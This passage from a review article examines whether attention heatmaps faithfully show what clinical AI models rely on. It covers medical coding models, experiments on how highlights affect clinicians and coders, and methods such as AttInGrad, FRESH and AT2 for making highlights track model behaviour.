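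### Sensible highlights on wrong predictions

A discharge summary mentions a stroke in 2011 that left the patient with a weak arm. The model wrongly assigns the code for a new stroke, and the heatmap highlights "stroke" and "weak arm", which both look like good evidence for that code.

Wrong predictions with plausible heatmaps are probably common. A model rarely suggests a diagnosis unrelated to the text, so there are usually related words to highlight even when it is wrong. Even a code that the model rejects has a heatmap. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.02, the darkest word in the heatmap for pneumonia may well be "cough". *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) also warns that models can produce seemingly sensible explanations for incorrect predictions.

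The reverse mistake is to reject a correct code because its heatmap looks odd. PLM-ICD can highlight a bracket next to "endocarditis" and still assign the correct code. According to Beckh and colleagues, the side effects of explanations in medical coding may include both over-trust and algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to avoid a system after seeing it err.

Some developers now acknowledge the limits of attention. Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026), in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, call attention maps an exploratory tool and cite the evidence that different attention weights can give the same prediction. Their solution is to have clinical experts judge whether the highlighted patterns are informative or "merely visually plausible". But this doesn't test faithfulness, because a pattern can make sense to a clinician even if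 the model didn't rely on it for its prediction.

### Examples chosen for publication

Papers usually print one or two heatmaps, and authors naturally choose clear ones. If only one heatmap in ten looked sensible, an author who looked at 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). With a transformer, the author can also choose which attention head to show. A systematic sample gives less favorable results, as when the physician in Mullenbach and colleagues' study rejected more than half of CAML's snippets.

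Critics of heatmaps also choose which examples to show. Jain and colleagues printed two notes in which very different attention weights left the prediction almost unchanged. To protect patients' privacy, they replaced all but the most relevant words with placeholder text, so readers can't judge the highlights in context. But they also plotted the results for all the test notes and put the plots for every model and dataset on a website. Researchers who present heatmaps as explanations could similarly print a random sample that includes wrong predictions, where privacy rules allow it.

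### Experiments with heatmaps on images

The largest experiment on how heatmaps affect clinicians used chest X-rays, not text. Sarah Jabbour and others (JAMA, 2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They saw a model's predictions for some patients, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

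The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps marked irrelevant features such as low bone density. The table gives the change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0% without a model.

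| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no model.

Michigan Engineering shows one of the cases, in which the heatmap clearly marked areas outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Many may not have known what to look for. Nearly 67% of the participants were unaware that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. A text heatmap might do better, since a highlight on "82-year-old" is easier to understand than one on a bone, but we can't tell from this experiment.

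Heatmaps also added little in a smaller study of brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans each. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether explanations help people judge when to trust a model. They randomly assigned 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool to nine groups. All the groups saw a network's predictions for photographs of birds. One group got no explanation, five got heatmaps and three got other kinds, such as a description of what would have to change in the image for the model to name a different bird. Participants then predicted whether the model would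 be right or wrong on particular images. Akula and Zhu counted two kinds of justified trust:

justified positive trust = share of the model's correct answers that the person expected to be correct

justified negative trust = share of the model's wrong answers that the person expected to be wrong

This is a better measure than asking people how much they trust a model, because someone who trusted it blindly would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. None of the heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations, while participants given two of the other kinds of explanation did significantly better than those given heatmaps. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants also rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

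The title is too broad, however. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heatmap over an image, and none of their five methods, which include LIME and several based on gradients, displays attention weights. The study is evidence that highlighting regions of a picture did not help laypeople predict a model's errors. We can't infer from it how a coder would respond to a highlighted drug name.

### Experiments with highlighted text

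Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a text heatmap in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, uses a language model to answer dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The same model highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage without being told which answer it had chosen. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and the passages. They also judged whether each passage supported the answer.

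Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Their response to CORA depended strongly on whether the passages seemed to support it:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

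When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and that physicians did not reliably notice when it didn't. A coder makes the same mistake by accepting the new-stroke code because "stroke" is highlighted.

The experiment doesn't prove that the passages caused the errors. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. The numbers for wrong answers are also small, and nobody saw CORA's answers without passages or the passages without highlights. The highlighted sentences came from reference texts, not from a patient's note, and a language model selected them without using attention weights.

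*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also reports over-reliance. Ten clinicians judged whether patients needed to go to hospital. They followed the system's advice 86% of the time on average, including when it was wrong, and the more experienced clinicians followed it more often. But the cases the system got wrong were also harder, so the clinicians might have made some of the same errors without it.

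### Experiments with medical coders

Gao and colleagues tested their coding system by having nine coders code the same ten records. Each coder worked in one of three modes: by hand, with code suggestions alone, or with the full interface, which adds the heatmap, the similar records and a slider for the number of suggestions. Both computer-assisted modes took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, roughly 30% to 40% less than coding by hand. The full interface gave the most accurate results but was slightly slower than suggestions alone.

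The heatmap's effect can't be separated from that of the other changes, because it came with two other aids and the bare version also lacked the researchers' improvements to the model's training. Nine coders were split over three modes, so some of the differences may be between people. The summary of the interviews afterwards reports the coders' views on the layout, the similar records and the slider, but none on the heatmap.

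In *MKE-Coder*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two novice and two intermediate coders code 100 Chinese records three times, with three-week breaks. The coders worked once alone, once with suggestions from an older model, and once with suggestions from MKE-Coder, which retrieves supporting sentences from the record. With MKE-Coder, the novices were 34% faster than alone and 26% faster than with the older model. The intermediate coders were 37% and 33% faster. Accuracy also improved, more for the novices. But MKE-Coder may also have suggested better codes than the older model, so we can't attribute all of the gains to the retrieved sentences.

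Suggested codes alone can save coders a lot of time. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, ran a randomised trial of a tool that suggests five to seven codes for a piece of text. They do not mention highlights. Among 15 coders in Norway and Sweden, the tool cut the median time for long notes by 123 seconds, or about 46%. It did not significantly change accuracy or the time spent on short notes. When a coding tool with highlights saves time, the whole saving may therefore come from its suggestions.

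None of these trials gave coders the same suggestions with and without highlights. A trial that did could also include some wrong codes and some highlights on random words, which would show whether highlights help coders catch wrong codes or make them accept more of them.

### Highlights as a search aid

Like a keyword search, highlights can help people find relevant text even if they don't show what the model relied on. Coders in Taiwan need an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record, according to *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*. Clinicians in outpatient practice spend nearly 80 minutes a day reviewing charts, by an estimate in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*. If a highlight takes a coder straight to "blood cultures grew *Staphylococcus aureus*", the coder can read the sentence and judge it, whether or not the model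 used it.

Highlights may also be safer than written explanations because they are easier to check. In a non-clinical experiment, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was a highlight than when it was written out. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with image heatmaps in a large study of clinicians and found severe over-reliance on the written ones, though these could be helpful when combined with heatmaps. Explanations in that study were most useful when good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. The highlights in the stroke example fail this condition because they look good even though the code is wrong.

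A search aid works only if the person using it then does the checking. You et al. asked coders to rate the retrieved evidence, and nearly half of the evidence sets got the top rating, defined as evidence that lets a coder trust the code and skip the rest of the record. Skipping the rest saves time, but the line that dates the stroke to 2011 may be on another page. The coders also said that seeing the evidence made them more tolerant of the system's mistakes. That tolerance is welcome unless it leads them to leave mistakes uncorrected, which would be dangerous.

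Attention highlights missed nearly half of the evidence spans in Edin and colleagues' test, so a coder who sees nothing highlighted for a code may wrongly conclude that the note doesn't support it. Highlights for suggested codes also don't help with diagnoses the model never suggested, so someone still has to read the note to find those.

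## Methods that bring highlights closer to what the model uses

A hospital that already runs a coding model can get better highlights without retraining it, by changing how the software scores each word. Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and gradients often went wrong on different tokens, so they multiplied the two scores and called the result AttInGrad. For code j, the token at position i gets

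AttInGradⱼᵢ = αⱼᵢ × ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ‖

where αⱼᵢ is the attention weight for that code, xᵢ is the token's input vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the double bars stand for length. A token needs both a fair amount of attention and a fair-sized gradient to score well.

Suppose that in the five-token note, 2.00 of the full stop's score of 2.25 comes from "metformin", which the encoder has mixed into that position, and the other 0.25 comes from the full stop itself. Leaving out a factor that all the tokens share, the gradient term is 0.30 × 4 + 0.40 × 2 = 2.00 for "metformin" and 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 for the full stop. Multiplying each term by the token's attention weight gives 0.60 for "metformin" and 0.04 for the full stop. The full stop drops from first place to third, just behind "takes" at 0.045.

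The table gives averages over ten seeds of the ordinary model. The standard for the first three rows is the evidence marked in MDACE.

| Measure | Attention | Gradient × input | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 36.6% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| Explanations with no highlight | 21.1% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Evidence spans with a highlighted token | 53.2% | 46.4% | 59.3% |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
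| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The deletion scores are a fair comparison because all three methods explain the same trained models. A random baseline scored 0.03 for comprehensiveness and 0.92 for sufficiency. The fall in empty explanations matters less in practice than it seems, because the 21.1% includes codes that the model failed to predict. For correctly predicted codes, the share of empty explanations was 9.1% with attention and 0.2% with AttInGrad.

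AttInGrad still misses about 41% of the evidence spans, and the plain gradient score does better on sufficiency. Because the formula uses a vector's length, which has no sign, it can't show whether a word counts for or against a code. AttInGrad also varies more between seeds than the gradient score, with a standard deviation in F1 of 3.2 points against 1.2. Seeds with more highlighted special tokens still do worse.

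Multiplying attention by a gradient term can't fully correct a heatmap whose attention is in the wrong place. Suppose "endocarditis" has a gradient term of 10 but an attention weight of only 0.01, because the final layer gets the diagnosis from a nearby bracket. If the bracket has a weight of 0.60 and a gradient term of 0.2, it scores 0.12 and still ranks above "endocarditis", which scores 0.10.

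The choice of gradient matters too. Multiplying attention by its own gradient, as Serrano and Smith did, gave an F1 of 34.8%, slightly below plain attention. That gradient measures the effect of a position, so it doesn't trace the effect back to the words. Attention rollout had an F1 of only 3.1%. LIME and SHAP took about 45 minutes per note on a data-centre GPU, which was too slow to test them properly.

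### Rescaling each word

Other repairs require retraining. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, add a learned number for each word in the vocabulary to the weighted average:

v = Σᵢ αᵢ s(wᵢ) hᵢ

The factor s(wᵢ) depends only on the word wᵢ, not its context. In the simplest version, the network learns one number per word and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's input vector. The idea comes from word-count models, which are easy to interpret because each word has a single weight.

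They tested this change on the MIMIC anaemia task by deleting words from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. When words were ranked by attention times its gradient, the change reduced the average number of deletions from 220 to 44. When words were ranked by raw attention, it reduced deletions only from 28% of the words to 24%, or from about 610 to 520 in an average note. Deleting only the most attended word flipped 3.0% of decisions before the change and 2.5% after it.

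The formula accounts for the difference. A hidden state's multiplier in the average is now αᵢ s(wᵢ), so a heatmap of αᵢ leaves out half of it. The gradient with respect to αᵢ is

∂p/∂αᵢ = p(1 − p) × s(wᵢ) × (β · hᵢ)

which includes the missing factor. A developer who adds the rescaling but goes on colouring words by attention alone would gain very little.

The loss in accuracy was small. For the LSTM, F1 on the anaemia task fell from 0.89 to 0.87 with one form of attention and stayed at 0.87 with the other. The fall from 220 to 44 may not be due to a better heatmap, because the two figures come from different trained models. Rescaled attention also beat gradients, integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores in 40 of 50 settings, but this comparison has the same problem, because those methods explained models without the rescaling.

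### Keeping hidden states distinct

Mohankumar and colleagues changed the encoder instead. They wanted to lower its conicity, the measure of how alike its hidden states are. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes the overlap at every step. If ĥₜ is the hidden state that an ordinary LSTM would produce and h̄ is the sum of the earlier ones, the new hidden state is

hₜ = ĥₜ − ((ĥₜ · h̄) / (h̄ · h̄)) h̄

which is at right angles to h̄. Their Diversity LSTM is less strict. It keeps the usual network and adds a penalty to the training objective:

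loss = −p(correct answer) + λ × conicity

with λ set to 0.5 for the clinical tasks.

| Encoder | Anaemia: conicity | Anaemia: accuracy | Diabetes: conicity | Diabetes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.46 | 88.5% | 0.61 | 92.3% |
| Diversity LSTM | 0.09 | 90.1% | 0.08 | 92.0% |
| Orthogonal LSTM | 0.12 | 90.2% | 0.12 | 87.1% |

The penalty lowers performance almost not at all here, while the strict version lowers it by about five points on diabetes. With the Diversity LSTM, Pearson's correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.63 to 0.72 for anaemia and from 0.65 to 0.76 for diabetes. The correlation with integrated gradients rose more, from 0.43 to 0.66 for anaemia and from 0.55 to 0.69 for diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the output more than before.

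Another of their tests is less convincing. They trained a separate network to pick a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict well, then measured the share of attention those words received. For anaemia, that share rose from 61% to 74%, but the set also grew from 19% to 24% of the note. The set received 3.2 times as much attention as it would have if attention were spread evenly across the note, and 3.1 times afterwards, so the ratio did not improve. For diabetes it did rise, from 1.6 to 2.3.

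Low conicity guarantees only that the hidden states differ from one another. An encoder could still store information about "metformin" in the hidden state for the full stop and something else in the hidden state for "metformin", even with the two vectors at right angles. On Yelp reviews, though, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% with the penalty, which suggests that words' information ends up at punctuation less often. These experiments all used LSTMs, so they don't show whether the penalty would help PLM-ICD.

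### Training attention on marked evidence

Developers who want the heatmap to highlight what a coder would mark can train the model to do so. Hua Cheng and others, who created MDACE, added a term to the training objective that penalises differences between the attention weights and the marked evidence spans. Edin and colleagues repeated this with their modified PLM-ICD, using 181 notes with marked evidence and nearly 48,000 without.

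The same study also tested two methods that need no marked evidence. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the input during training, so that small changes in a word's vector have less effect. Token masking starts with two copies of a trained model and keeps one fixed. For each batch of notes, it searches for a mask that hides as much of the input as possible while barely changing the predictions. The resulting mask hides about 90% of the input. The method then trains the other copy to give the same output with and without the mask, and to stay close to the fixed copy.

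The table gives the token F1 on MDACE, in per cent, for each form of training and each way of scoring words.

| Score | Ordinary training | Marked evidence | Token masking | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| Gradient × input | 31.6 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.2 |

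Training on marked evidence raises attention's F1 by 5.6 points but hardly affects the gradient scores. Edin and colleagues suspect that this training mainly improves the heatmap and that the model still relies on much the same words. They argue that if the model had learned to use better evidence, other explanation methods should show it too.

I find this argument fairly persuasive, because the gradient scores can detect small changes.

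Token masking and gradient regularisation both raised the F1 of gradient × input by about 1.5 points, so a real shift in evidence would probably have changed the score. The F1 for predicting codes also suggests no real shift, since it was 67.5% with marked evidence and 67.7% without. But 181 notes may be too few to change what the model uses.

A heatmap repaired by this training is still useful because the training changes the attention weights the model computes with, whereas a filter that hides punctuation changes only the display. If attention moves from a bracket to "endocarditis", the encoder has to make the useful information available at that position. However, that information may come from other words. A model that infers endocarditis from six weeks of antibiotics could learn to store that inference at the word "endocarditis", and the heatmap would then highlight the diagnosis even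 though the model relied on the antibiotics.

The deletion scores are somewhat concerning. With marked evidence, attention's sufficiency worsened from 0.29 to 0.42, while its comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.84. The sufficiency of gradient × input also worsened, from 0.17 to 0.26, so part of the change probably comes from how the model handles missing text rather than from the heatmap.

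Token masking and gradient regularisation didn't reduce coding accuracy either, with F1 scores of 68.1% and 68.0%. Masking added about 2.5 hours of training, while regularisation took about 36 hours in total, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. Their benefit to attention is too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. Both methods were meant to make the models rely on fewer irrelevant words, but Edin and colleagues couldn't establish that they did.

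### Labels from language models and keyword extractors

Having people mark evidence is expensive, so Li and colleagues used Gemini 2 Flash instead. They trained PLM-ICD on the 50 most common codes with an extra loss that rewards attention on the marked tokens. The F1 for predicting codes hardly changed, going from 73.4% to 73.3%. The position-independent F1 of the top 50 tokens, measured against the human marks in RD-IV-10, rose only from 12.2% to 13.2%.

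The design of the loss may limit what a model can learn from it. Attention weights sum to 1, so the loss is lowest when they are spread evenly over all the marked tokens. If the phrase "history of hypertension" is marked, a model that minimised the loss would colour "of" as darkly as "hypertension", whichever word the prediction depended on.

Li and colleagues got much better highlights by replacing the coding model with one that labels stretches of text. The new model treats each piece of evidence as a named entity whose type is the ICD code, and it predicts a code when it finds a span for it. Its token F1 for highlights was 27.0%, compared with 12.0% for PLM-ICD. For code prediction, the average F1 over codes fell from 61.1% to 53.5%, though the F1 pooled over all predictions fell only from 68.2% to 67.8%. Every predicted code comes with a span, but the span may not be all that the model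 used, because the encoder also processes the surrounding text.

Even training attention on labels unrelated to the task can change a deletion score. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) trained a transformer's attention to resemble the output of TextRank, a keyword extractor that scores words by their links to neighbouring words. On one task, predicting how a treatment affected an outcome from a clinical trial report, the share of tokens they had to delete to flip a decision fell from 25% to 14%, while F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.80. TextRank scores words without using the model, so the likeliest explanation is that the training changed the model itself, perhaps by reducing how much the encoder mixes words together, as they suggest.

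### A simpler model that imitates the coder

Wood-Doughty and colleagues explained DR-CAML, a variant of CAML, without changing it. They fitted 8,922 linear models to its predictions, one per code. Each linear model uses only a note's word counts and is trained to reproduce DR-CAML's log-probability, without access to the true codes. Its explanation is exact for its own output, because each word's contribution is its count times a fixed weight.

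How well this explains DR-CAML depends on how closely the linear models imitate it. Their outputs had a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's, and they ranked the codes DR-CAML assigned above the others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. But nearly all of the 8,922 codes are irrelevant to any one note, so a high AUC is easy to get. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared yes-or-no decisions, the F1 was only 0.42. They attribute part of the gap to outputs that aren't proper probabilities, which makes a cut-off of 0.5 unsuitable.

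Replacing DR-CAML with its linear imitation would make the coding less accurate. The imitation's F1 against the true codes was 0.33, compared with 0.54 for DR-CAML, and its precision at 8 was 48% instead of 70%. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest keeping DR-CAML for the predictions and showing the linear explanation only when the two models agree. The models can still reach the same answer for different reasons, however. A model of word counts ignores context, so it can't reproduce the way a convolution handles "no evidence of pneumonia".

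### Selecting words before predicting

The surest way to make highlights match what a model uses is to give the model only the highlighted words. In 2020, Sarthak Jain, Sarah Wiegreffe, Yuval Pinter and Byron Wallace, who had been on opposite sides of the attention dispute, proposed a method called FRESH that does this. A first model processes the whole text and scores the words. The software keeps the top 10% or 20%, and a second model trains and predicts using only those words.

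Chrysostomou and Aletras used FRESH to test their keyword-trained attention. The table gives F1 scores for a model that saw the full text and for second models that saw only the selected words.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Ordinary attention | Keyword-trained attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial outcomes | 10% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
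| Film reviews | 20% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Tweets | 20% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

How much performance the model loses depends on the task. It loses almost none on clinical trial reports, probably because a few phrases state the result. It loses more on tweets, which are so short that a fifth of one may be only a handful of words. In medical coding, the loss could be small for diagnoses that the summary names outright. It would probably be larger for forecasts such as readmission, which may depend on weak signs scattered across the note.

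The guarantee covers only the second model. Suppose the first model detects endocarditis from the antibiotics, then selects the word "endocarditis" from the phrase "rule out endocarditis". The second model receives that word and assigns the code. The highlight shows everything the second model received, but it does not show that the first model selected the word because of the antibiotics. The selected words may also have unequal effects, and a highlight of 200 tokens does not show which of them mattered.

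### Coders that write out their evidence

Recent coding systems often use a language model that quotes evidence as it assigns codes. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write each evidence span and then the code it supports. They first trained it to match 200,000 short spans to codes, then to find such spans in whole notes, using only 248 documents with evidence for the second step.

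The system did not lose accuracy. On MDACE, with about 70,000 possible codes, its F1 was 57.2%, compared with 54.8% for PLM-ICD and 46.0% for the better of two systems built on GPT-5. On a set of outpatient notes, it scored 67.3% and PLM-ICD scored 21.0%, though PLM-ICD was trained mostly on hospital discharge summaries. Nearly 99% of the quoted spans appeared word for word in the note, and 74.5% overlapped with evidence the annotators had marked.

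These figures measure whether the quotations are genuine and plausible. They don't show that the codes depend on the quotations, because the model can still read the entire note when it writes each code. In a comparison without the span library, training the model to write evidence first raised F1 from 36.8% to 43.9%. This suggests that the quotations help, but the gain could also come from what the model learned in training.

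Because the two-stage training teaches the model to assign codes to isolated spans, a researcher could give it each quotation without the note and see whether it produces the same code. The researcher could then delete the quotation from the note and run the model again to see whether the code depended on it.

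## Attention heatmaps for models that generate text

A language model that writes an answer or a summary produces one token at a time. For each new token, every attention head in every layer computes new weights over the note, the instructions and the text already written. The model has no final layer like PLM-ICD's, which computes one row of weights per prediction. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 20,480 sets of weights for a 20-token sentence.

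Whoever draws the heatmap has to choose layers and heads, as with ClinicalBERT, and also which output tokens to average over. Suppose a model with only three heads reads the five-token note and writes "diabetes".

| Token | Head A | Head B | Head C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| denies | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| pain | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| takes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| metformin | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
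| . | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The darkest word is different in each head. The average across heads is darkest on the full stop, mainly because head B puts nearly all its attention there, as heads with an attention sink do.

### Highlights from the final layer

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on records from a Taiwanese hospital to sort surgical patients into five classes of anaesthetic risk. For the heatmap, they averaged the final layer's attention weights over all heads, merged word pieces into phrases and ranked the phrases by the attention they received from the output token. For one patient in class III, the top 30 phrases included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old".

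Chen and colleagues report no test of these highlights, such as deleting the phrases or comparing them with gradients or random phrases. In one passage they write that the attention confirms the model's focus on terms such as diabetes and stroke. The evidence supports only their more cautious description in another passage, where they call the highlights exploratory because some of the most attended tokens were nonspecific or administrative.

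In one ablation, which did not involve attention, they left out the fields about the anaesthesia plan, and F1 fell from 0.780 to 0.734. Anaesthetists may choose the plan partly because of the risk class, so some of the model's accuracy seems to come from a decision that already reflects the class it is meant to predict. A reader who saw "cirrhosis" and "diabetes" highlighted would have no reason to suspect this.

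### Tracing a summary back to the record

Clinicians who read a generated summary mostly want to know where each sentence came from. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinTrace, a method that needs no training and uses the model's attention to trace each sentence to its source.

ClinTrace first splits the source text into sentences. For each token t that the model writes, it averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, which gives one weight āₜ(i) for each source token i. It adds up these weights within each source sentence S and assigns the written token to the sentence with the largest total:

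cₜ = max over S of Σ_{i in S} āₜ(i)

Each generated sentence then cites every source sentence that a large enough share of its tokens belongs to. The generated sentence's groundedness score is the mean or maximum of its cₜ values, and a low score flags the sentence as possibly invented.

The test data were 1,662 online consultations, 257 of them with a photograph, and 1,603 chest X-ray reports from the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data. For the X-ray reports, the model had to write the short "impression" from the longer "findings". A separate language model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed the source sentences that supported each written sentence and judged whether the source fully supported it. Yan and colleagues used these lists as the reference. The table gives F1 for the citations on texts without images, and AUC for detecting sentences that lack full support.

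| Model | Citations, X-ray reports | Citations, consultations | Detection by groundedness | Detection by text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 92.2% | 88.5% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 97.2% | 94.1% | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Random citations scored 27% to 31%, so ClinTrace looks like a good search aid. But these scores measure agreement with another model about which text supports a sentence. Yan and colleagues did not test whether deleting the cited sentences would change the generated text, and they describe the method as "correlational, not causal".

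Their comparison with simpler methods is also weak. Matching sentences by similarity scored only 32% to 40%, which is surprising because impressions largely restate the findings. They used a stronger similarity model in their detection tests but not in their citation tests.

A sentence can be wrong even when its citation is correct. When HuatuoGPT's citations matched the reference exactly, only 63% of the sentences were fully supported. One printed report says that fluid around the right lung has decreased and fluid around the left is unchanged. Qwen's summary describes the fluid as "stable or decreased", without saying which side changed.

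Yan and colleagues suggest withholding the least grounded sentences for review. With HuatuoGPT, withholding 20% of sentences raised the share of sentences in the summaries with full support from 61.7% to 72.6%. For every 1,000 sentences, 200 would be withheld, and about 164 of those lack full support. Another 219 sentences that lack full support would stay in the summaries without a flag. With Qwen, the gain was only two or three percentage points. Yan and colleagues credit HuatuoGPT's medical training for its better result, but the two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that.

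The groundedness score also seems to reflect things other than support. In two printed examples, the bare header "IMPRESSION:" scored 0.034 and 0.035, about as high as the best-supported sentence. Scores also fell almost steadily from the first sentence of a summary to the last, which Yan and colleagues link to attention spreading thinner as the text grows. Speculation tends to come at the end of a summary, so flagging the last sentence might catch many of the same errors, though the paper doesn't test this.

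Even the high scores are small. One sentence scored 0.035, and the findings behind it contain four sentences, so together those four can have received at most 14% of the attention. The rest went to the instructions, to text the model had already written and probably to attention sinks.

*LCDS* (2025), a system that writes discharge summaries, offers a similar display without using attention. GPT-4o reads each finished sentence and identifies the sentences in the record that support it, which the interface highlights when the user clicks. Like Gemini's evidence spans for medical codes, these highlights help readers check the output but don't show what the model relied on.

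### Learning how much each head should count

ClinTrace weights every head equally. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows that this can fail badly. In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head attends to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the text. Two others attend to unrelated words, and the average over all heads is highest on a token with no apparent link to the answer.

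Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head, so that the combined weights predict what happens when text disappears. The score of source token i is

wᵢ = Σ over layers ℓ and heads h of θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(i)

where Aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the token, averaged over the words of the sentence to be explained. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers take a text and a sentence that the model wrote about it.
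2. They hide each token of the text with a probability of one half and record how likely the model now is to write the same sentence. They do this 32 times with different random choices.
3. For each of the 32 versions, they add up the scores wᵢ of the tokens that stayed visible.
4. They adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, converted to log-odds.

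With 2,000 training texts, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, a new heatmap needs no deletions and takes less than half as long to compute as a single run.

In the three-head example, training might produce coefficients of 1 for head A, 0 for head B and 0.1 for head C. "Metformin" would then score 0.71, and no other token would score more than 0.12.

Hiding many tokens at once also helps measure the effect of repeated facts. In the earlier note with two mentions of diabetes, removing one had no effect. When the software hides each mention half the time, it sometimes hides both, and the average effect of a mention is 0.4.

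Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models by removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measuring the fall in log-probability:

top-5 drop = log p(sentence | whole text) − log p(sentence | text without the top 5)

Logarithms suit generated text because any particular sentence has a tiny probability. A fall from 0.020 to 0.002 is a difference of 0.018, but a difference of 2.3 in natural logarithms. Another test measured how well the scores ranked the effects of further random deletions. AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients on these tests, and did about as well as methods that need dozens of deletions for every new text. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

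This is the best evidence so far that attention weights in generative models can indicate which text matters, provided that someone first calibrates them against deletions. The tests somewhat favour AT2 because it learned to predict the effects of deletions, which the tests also measure, though on new texts. Its scores are additive, so they can't represent how "no" reverses the meaning of "pneumonia". Attention also reflects all the words the model might have written next. If "pneumonia" has a probability of 0.5 and "heart failure" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, whichever it writes.

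None of the test data was clinical, and each model needs its own coefficients. A hospital could learn them from its notes if it runs a model whose attention weights it can read. These coefficients could replace the plain average in ClinTrace, and the training runs would produce the deletion results that ClinTrace lacks.

### An audit of heatmaps on chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran three kinds of test on heatmaps from medical vision-language models, which read an image and a question and write an answer. These models cut the image into patches and process each patch much like a word, so the heatmap colours patches. The tests covered three versions of Google's MedGemma and three other models, with two ordinary X-ray classifiers for comparison.

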